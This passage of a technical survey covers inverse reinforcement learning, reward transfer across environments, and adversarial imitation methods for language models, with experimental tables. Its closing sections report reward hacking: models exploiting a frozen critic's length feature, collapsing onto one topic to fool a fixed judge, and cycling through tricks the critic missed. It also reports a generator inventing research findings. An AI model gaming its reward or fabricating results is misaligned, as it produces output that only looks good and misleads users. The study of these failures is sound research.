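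Those constants can make the guarantee useless in practice. For the usual entropy bonus, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but they describe the worst case. The bound also gets worse as the expert becomes less random.

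They tested the role of the second principal angle on a windy grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the probability that the wind displaced the agent varied from 1% to 100%. Stronger wind increased the angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid with swapped actions, much like those of the miswired car. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, which is a lot for a small grid but not surprising given the constants.

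### Known targets and mistaken dynamics

Often the user needs the reward to work in only one particular new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The obvious method first estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then solves for the best policy in the new environment. Any error in the estimated reward carries over into the second step.

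Hao and colleagues instead solve both environments' Bellman equations together. These equations set the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The joint solution removes the first-order effect of errors in the source environment's equations, so halving such an error would cut its effect to roughly a quarter, compared with half in the two-stage method. An experiment in a sepsis treatment simulator supported the comparison. According to Villin and colleagues, the guarantee requires source data that cover the states and actions the new policy will visit. A better estimator also cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same expert behaviour, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

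A related problem arises when the algorithm's model of the expert's environment is wrong. Viano and colleagues studied this mismatch in 2021 and proposed a more robust algorithm. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of expert behaviour, a reward learned using the wrong transition rules is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in any environment, including the one where the expert acted. This is again a worst case over rewards of any size.

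When the reward is fixed and bounded, a small change in the dynamics does limited damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state-action pair the old and new next-state probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation. At each step, the new rules divert at most a share δ of the runs, and a diverted run loses at most 1/(1 − γ) in later rewards. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, shows that the return of any fixed policy changes by at most

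γδ/(1 − γ)².

For the icy road, δ = 0.1 and the bound is 9, while the expert's actual loss is 4.74. By the same argument, the policy's occupancy measure changes by at most γδ/(1 − γ) in total variation. On ice this bound is 0.9, and the actual change is 0.474.

Both bounds grow with the horizon, the first one quadratically. They suggest that a good policy or a correct reward will still work if the dynamics change slightly. However, they hold only for rewards of limited size, so they do not cover a learned reward with large hidden shaping terms.

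### Choosing which environment to demonstrate in

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Villin and colleagues consider a robotics lab that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In each round, their algorithm picks one environment from a fixed list and receives one or more demonstrations there. The reward is a weighted sum of known features.

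The algorithm measures how much each environment would reveal by how strongly the soft-optimal policy there responds to small changes in the weights. Let H_P be the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value in environment P, and let H be the sum of these matrices over the rounds so far. For a direction v in the space of weights, vᵀH_P v is large if a change in that direction would noticeably change the expert's behaviour, and zero for a shaping term. The information gain of P is

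g(P) = max over v of vᵀH_P v / vᵀHv,

where v ranges over directions that the available environments can reveal. A large value means that good performance in P depends on some aspect of the reward about which the data so far contain little.

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the reward estimate is accurate enough, the loss from using it in P is at most about g(P) times a squared error that is the same for every environment. They therefore ask for the next demonstration in the environment where the estimated gain is largest. Because the gain depends on the unknown reward, the theory requires a warm-up phase in which the expert visits each environment in turn.

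After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in every environment on the list is of order

d*d_U/(nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of directions that the environments on the list can reveal between them, and d* is a related measure of complexity that grows with the randomness of the dynamics. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The corresponding bound for visiting every environment in turn replaces d_U with the number of environments, so a list of 100 that reveals only five directions would make it 20 times larger.

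For an environment P that is not on the list, there is a second term of order g_⊥(P)B², where B is the maximum length of the weight vector and g_⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on directions that no environment on the list reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. For example, if the list contains only cars with the original wiring, demonstrations cannot show whether the expert values going straight or staying on the road.

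Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each algorithm 100 demonstrations of 100 steps from lists of ten deterministic environments, then evaluated the results on 1,000 new environments with random transitions. In a "uniformly diverse" list, every pair of environments is about equally different, while an "arbitrarily diverse" list contains some environments that resemble each other and others that are unlike the rest. The table gives the worst loss over the 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The loss includes both the reward and the entropy bonus.

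| Method | Environments demonstrated | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection | Chosen each round | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | In turn, then chosen | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | Chosen each round | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL | In turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
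| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |

Villin and colleagues group GAIL with the reward-learning methods and say that only cloning and RIME used a single policy in all environments. This implies that they trained a new policy on GAIL's learned reward in each new environment, so GAIL's figure of 96.1 measures how well its critic works as a reusable reward, not how well its original policy copes with new dynamics. The original policy might have done about as well as cloning. The theory predicts a poor result for the reused critic, since the critic becomes constant as the learner approaches the expert. Villin and colleagues give no settings for GAIL, so it is hard to tell how much the result would have improved with better regularisation or earlier stopping.

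When all the demonstrations came from a single environment, cloning beat inverse reinforcement learning on both lists, contrary to the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. Learning a reward had an advantage once the demonstrations came from several environments. On the arbitrarily diverse list, however, visiting the environments in turn was hardly better than cloning, and nearly all the benefit came from choosing them well.

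The average second principal angle also proved a poor guide to which lists would be more useful. It was only 0.03 radians (about 2°) on the uniformly diverse lists and 0.57 radians (33°) on the arbitrarily diverse ones, yet rewards learned from the uniformly diverse lists transferred better. This does not contradict the two-expert theorem, which gives only an upper bound and considers environments in pairs, whereas ten environments together can provide more information than any two of them.

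In a second experiment, the algorithm chose among 100 mazes with the same rewards at up to three goal positions. Without a warm-up, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When the rest of such a maze is open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable positions are equally valuable. An expert's failure to reach a goal can therefore be informative if the expert knows the goals are out of reach and behaves as the model assumes.

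The warm-up, which the proof requires, made performance worse in practice. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, using a third of the demonstrations for it increased the loss on the list by about 15%. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations. This worked fairly well on the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than taking turns.

The experiments are small, and they match the theory's assumptions unusually well. The features were separate indicators for each state-action pair, the experts were exactly soft-optimal, and the algorithm was given their level of randomness. Villin and colleagues prove that an expert whose behaviour fits a slightly different reward adds an error proportional to the expert's loss, which more demonstrations cannot remove. The theory does not cover deterministic experts. Each time the method updates the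 reward, it must also solve a reinforcement-learning problem for every environment it has used, which would take a lot of computation for a realistic robot.

### One policy for several environments

Robust imitation avoids retraining by learning a single policy that works under many dynamics. RIME, which Chae and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from experts in randomly sampled environments. In Villin and colleagues' experiment, RIME did well after training on the uniformly diverse lists, with a worst loss of 4.9. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, its loss was 24.5, which was higher than the loss of a policy cloned from a single environment.

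A single policy has to compromise when different environments require different actions in the same state. Suppose a driver does not know whether the car has the original or the miswired controls. A policy that swerves with probability p has a return of 1/(0.1 + 0.9p) in the original car and 1/(1 − 0.9p) in the miswired one. The worst-case return is highest at p = 0.5, where the policy gets 1.82 in either car. A driver who knew the correct reward and could retrain in each car would get 10 in both.

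Memory helps a robust policy because it lets the agent work out which environment it is in. A driver who picks the first command at random and repeats it if the car stays on the road averages 5.5 in either car. The remaining loss comes from the half of drives in which the first command puts the car in the ditch.

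## Language models: matching the distribution of text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x,y₁) × π(y₃|x,y₁,y₂) and so on.

Generating a response with a language model fits the decision process of the earlier sections. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known. The example responses come from the expert, which is often a stronger language model.

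### Why matching occupancy means matching whole texts

In the road example, a lottery between two drivers had the same occupancy measure as a single erratic driver, although their individual drives looked quite different. That cannot happen with text, because each state contains its own history. If p(x) is the probability of the prompt, the occupancy of choosing token yₜ after the first t − 1 tokens is

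ρ = (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ × p(x) × π(y₁…yₜ|x).

The factors in front of π are the same for every model, so two models with equal occupancy measures assign the same probability to every opening passage, including every complete text. Matching the occupancy measure therefore fixes the whole distribution of returns, not only the average.

Suppose an expert writes "yes, certainly" half the time and "no, sorry" the other half. A model that used each word in each position as often as the expert, but picked the two words independently, would write "yes, sorry" a quarter of the time. Its occupancy measure would differ from the expert's, because the expert never writes "sorry" after "yes".

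However, states hardly ever recur. Two answers that differ in their first word share no later state, even if the rest is identical, so total variation treats a paraphrase as a complete mismatch. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens. Any useful critic has to generalise across texts, using either a language model's representation of their meaning or a short list of features.

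Most of the methods below give each complete response a single reward, in effect treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. This choice of state and action does not change the distribution of texts.

### What a critic can add to cloning

Language models usually learn from example responses by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of behaviour cloning that raises the probability of each recorded token given the text before it. The token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response, so SFT minimises the KL divergence from the expert's distribution of texts to the model's. SFT is therefore a form of distribution matching that needs no critic.

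Training a reward can lead to the same place. Suppose a model maximises a reward r minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before training. Its best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, choose r to make the expert's responses as probable as possible under π_r. Following the gradient raises r on the expert's responses and lowers it on the model's own, as the price-setting algorithm did for state-action pairs. But the target is still the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is why cloning and reward learning coincide when their model classes match.

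A critic can still help if the two methods differ in some other way. In Cai and colleagues' work, they differ because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the demonstrations contain only answers. Cloning an answer would require summing its probability over every chain of reasoning that might precede it, which is infeasible. Reinforcement learning only requires sampling a chain and scoring the answer at the end. The critic compares answers without constraining the reasoning, much as imitation from video compares states without constraining the actions.

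A critic may also restrict the reward to chosen features, or give useful feedback on mistakes that no demonstration contains. A critic that starts from a pretrained language model already encodes knowledge, such as arithmetic. Wulfmeier and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative to likelihood training for language models in 2024, before most of the work on reasoning.

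### RARO: comparing answers in pairs

In Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), one language model plays both policy and critic. Each round works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer, 16 times over.
2. As critic, it receives the question, one of these answers and the expert's answer. It reasons about them and names the expert's answer or declares a tie.
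3. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer correctly and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie.
4. A single reinforcement-learning update trains both roles, favouring outputs that scored above the average for their group.

Cai and colleagues first considered a critic that judges one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert, this critic could only guess, which made the reward noisy. With the tie option, a critic that is less than 55% sure does better on average by declaring a tie, so at a perfect match the policy gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random reward. Like GAIL's reward at a perfect match, this constant reward gives no information about which answers are better.

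The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The tasks were combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving mathematics problems (DeepMath) and writing poems to order. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for Countdown and judged the poems against published ones. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the original, 7B |
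|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from an exact checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | Not applicable |

RARO did better than every method that lacked a checker, but extra computation accounts for part of its lead over SFT. On Countdown, SFT scored 40.7% however many reasoning tokens it was allowed. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 54.4% with 2,048, so it needed more than 512 tokens to pull clearly ahead. Computation alone was not enough, because the method in the third row also had 2,048 tokens and learned almost nothing on Countdown. Training with the critic taught the model to use the tokens to try combinations and reject those that failed.

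The critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem with the 7B model and used the critic to choose one by knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. This again uses more computation per question, and the gain shows that the critic can rank answers from the model it was trained with.

### Reinforced adversarial learning: a separate judge

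RARO still performed worse than training with an exact checker. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) closed that gap with a separate judge that can be much larger than the model it trains. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), is closer to GAIL than RARO is. The judge receives a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability D that the answer comes from the reference set. The generator receives D as its reward, and the judge trains alongside it as an ordinary classifier.

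Using D itself keeps the reward between 0 and 1. With an ideal judge, D = P/(P + Q), where P and Q are the probabilities of an answer under the reference set and the generator. The generator's average reward is then

Σ Q × P/(P + Q) = ½ − ¼ Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q).

The last sum is twice the χ² divergence that LS-IQ minimises, so the average reward reaches its maximum of ½ only when the two distributions match. Each generator update holds the judge fixed, so training doesn't follow the gradient of this divergence exactly.

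Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with exact answers, using Qwen3 models throughout. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Task and generator | SFT | Exact checker | RAL, judge of the same size | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers, 0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown as a coding task, 1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
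| Molecular formula from a text code for the structure, 8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

On the chemistry task, the generator learned faster with RAL than with the exact checker, probably because RAL's reward is graded. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, the checker gives each a 0 and the generator learns nothing, whereas the judge can still score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off. On all three tasks, higher judge scores went with smaller errors.

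The comparison favours RAL in several ways. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the baselines, and its best results needed judges four to nineteen times the size of the generator. They tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off, so the 0.5% for multiplication comes from a small model that had to write an eight-digit product directly, without working it out first. On chemistry, where reasoning seems to matter less, plain SFT beat every version of RAL.

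The judge's instructions also gave it information beyond the reference answers. For multiplication, they described the references as exact products, and for Countdown, they listed the rules of a valid solution. A judge that can do some arithmetic could use this information to check answers itself. RAL needs no checking program, but its signal on these tasks came from the judge's existing abilities as well as the samples.

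The hardest test, which had no right answer, was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. A 32B generator wrote the abstracts, and a 235B judge compared them with real ones. Biomedical researchers then saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The rate was 44% for the same generator before training and between 21% and 37% for three frontier models. A panel of five language models made this mistake less often than the researchers did, 35% of the time for the trained generator.

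The trained generator wrote abstracts that cited preliminary findings and based hypotheses on them. It had no findings to work from, so it must have invented them. Real abstracts also contain such passages, and a critic that receives only the title and the text cannot check whether the experiments took place.

### PARED: a reward made of readable features

It is hard to tell what a large judge rewards. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead describe each response by only eight numbers. Two are another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five measure how much of the text belongs to each of five topics, and the last is length. Their method, PARED, fits a logistic classifier to these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and uses log D as the reward. It refits the classifier on recent responses as the model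 trains.

Wiliński and colleagues show that the classifier can do no better than chance exactly when the model and the expert agree on the averages of all the features, their squares and their products. These define the class of test functions. A false answer therefore gets the same reward as a true one with the same length, topics and ratings.

The main experiment used 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, to train Qwen2.5-3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each trained model's responses against those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties. It also includes two baselines and a repeat of the experiment with Gemma 3-4B. The first baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one, here the expert's, relative to the other. The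 second maximises the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Ratings only | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then ratings | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved on SFT for both models. The gain could have come from information in the demonstrations that SFT had not captured, or from the ratings, since the 27-billion-parameter rating model supplies judgements that the demonstrations do not contain. Without SFT, the ratings alone did as well as PARED on Qwen and much better on Gemma. They also did better on Gemma after SFT. Only the Qwen result after SFT suggests that learning the feature weights from the demonstrations helps.

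Closer matching does not explain that result. Wiliński and colleagues measured the squared MMD between the model's features and the expert's. This measure fell from 0.065 to 0.020 when PARED started from the original Qwen model. When PARED started from the fine-tuned model, whose features SFT had already brought close to the expert's, it rose from 0.008 to 0.024, although the responses won more comparisons.

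### Losses derived from an IPM

It is also possible to remove the critic altogether. SPIN, a 2024 method, does this by starting from an IPM, and Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, give a slightly different derivation for their own method, FEST.If the test functions f(x,y) can take any size, the IPM has no upper limit. Yan and colleagues therefore take the difference between f's average on expert responses and its average on the model's own, and pass it through log σ, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which levels off as the difference grows. Next they assume that the model is always the best policy for f with a KL penalty. The formula for π_r then works in reverse and gives f from the model:

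f(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x).

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when f compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting f and averaging over pairs gives the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where y⁺ is the expert's response and y⁻ is one the model has just written. Moving the average outside log σ can only raise the loss, so the final expression is an upper bound on the one before it. It is also the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response. The critic has become the ratio of the current model to the reference model.

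The loss pulls the trained model toward the reference model as well as the expert. With unlimited data and a fixed reference model, its gradient vanishes where π^(1+β) is proportional to π_E × π_ref^β. Suppose the expert gives a certain answer 80% of the time and the reference model gives it 50%. The trained model settles at 78% if β = 0.1 and at 67% if β = 1. Replacing the reference with the latest model after each round would remove the pull toward the original reference.

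FEST adds the loss to reinforcement learning with an exact checker. Yan and colleagues trained a 1.5B mathematics model on 128 worked solutions and about 46,000 other problems with only final answers. The better of two versions of FEST averaged 42.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 39.8% for reinforcement learning alone and 40.6% for reinforcement learning that also covered the 128 problems. The 40.6% result is the fairest baseline because FEST also generates answers to those 128 problems at every step. The gain is small given standard deviations of about 1 point, but it recurred with other random sets of solutions.

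In an ablation that isolates the adversarial part, cloning the 128 solutions with a decaying weight alongside reinforcement learning gave 39.9%, hardly more than reinforcement learning alone. The rest of the gain over that baseline came from lowering the probability of the model's own responses. Most of the total improvement still came from the checker, and when Yan and colleagues trained with SPIN or SFT alone on the 128 solutions, both overfitted almost at once.

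### When the model leaves the reward's training data

All these methods keep updating their critic, or the samples that take its place. When Wiliński and colleagues instead fitted PARED's classifier once and froze it, the fine-tuned Qwen model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The responses grew because the classifier rewarded length. In the classifier for adults, the two length terms alone multiply the odds of "expert" by about ten over that range. Length had been a fair sign of the expert in the original data, but that data contained few responses as long as those the model went on to write. By the end, the classifier nearly always ranked the model's responses above the expert's, although the model won only 58.1% of its comparisons with the original model.

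With refitting, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Once the model's responses became longer than the expert's, the next classifier penalized extra length, but a frozen critic can't adjust in this way when a new policy is trained on it.

Bou and colleagues saw a more extreme failure when they asked a model for plausible research abstracts without naming a field. They showed each abstract beside a real one to a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and rewarded the model when Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they instead trained the judge alongside the model, the model wrote varied abstracts, almost all of them biomedical. The two judges differed in more than whether they were updated,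 because Haiku had never trained on the real abstracts.

If a designer can spot the feature that a model will exploit, removing it may be simpler than refitting the classifier and work nearly as well. When Wiliński and colleagues dropped length from PARED's features, the frozen classifier reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. Finding and removing such a feature is much harder with a language-model critic, which has no list of features to inspect.

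A critic that trains only on the latest responses can also forget older ones. Without a store of old answers, RARO's policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, until the critic labelled every comparison a tie. Accuracy for the 1.5B model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Cai and colleagues therefore draw half of the critic's examples from all earlier rounds, and Bou and colleagues replayed old abstracts in the grant experiment. Even so, the rewards for poems and the success rate for grant abstracts kept rising and falling.

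The critic's ability sets another limit. On the coding version of Countdown, RAL's smaller judges stopped improving the generator or made it worse, and only the larger ones kept finding differences worth correcting. A critic that can no longer detect differences performs at chance whether or not the texts match.

Joint training also leaves open how useful the final critic is by itself. Cai and colleagues report that their critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that its written explanations do not form a stable set of standards. None of the results above come from training a new model using the final critic.
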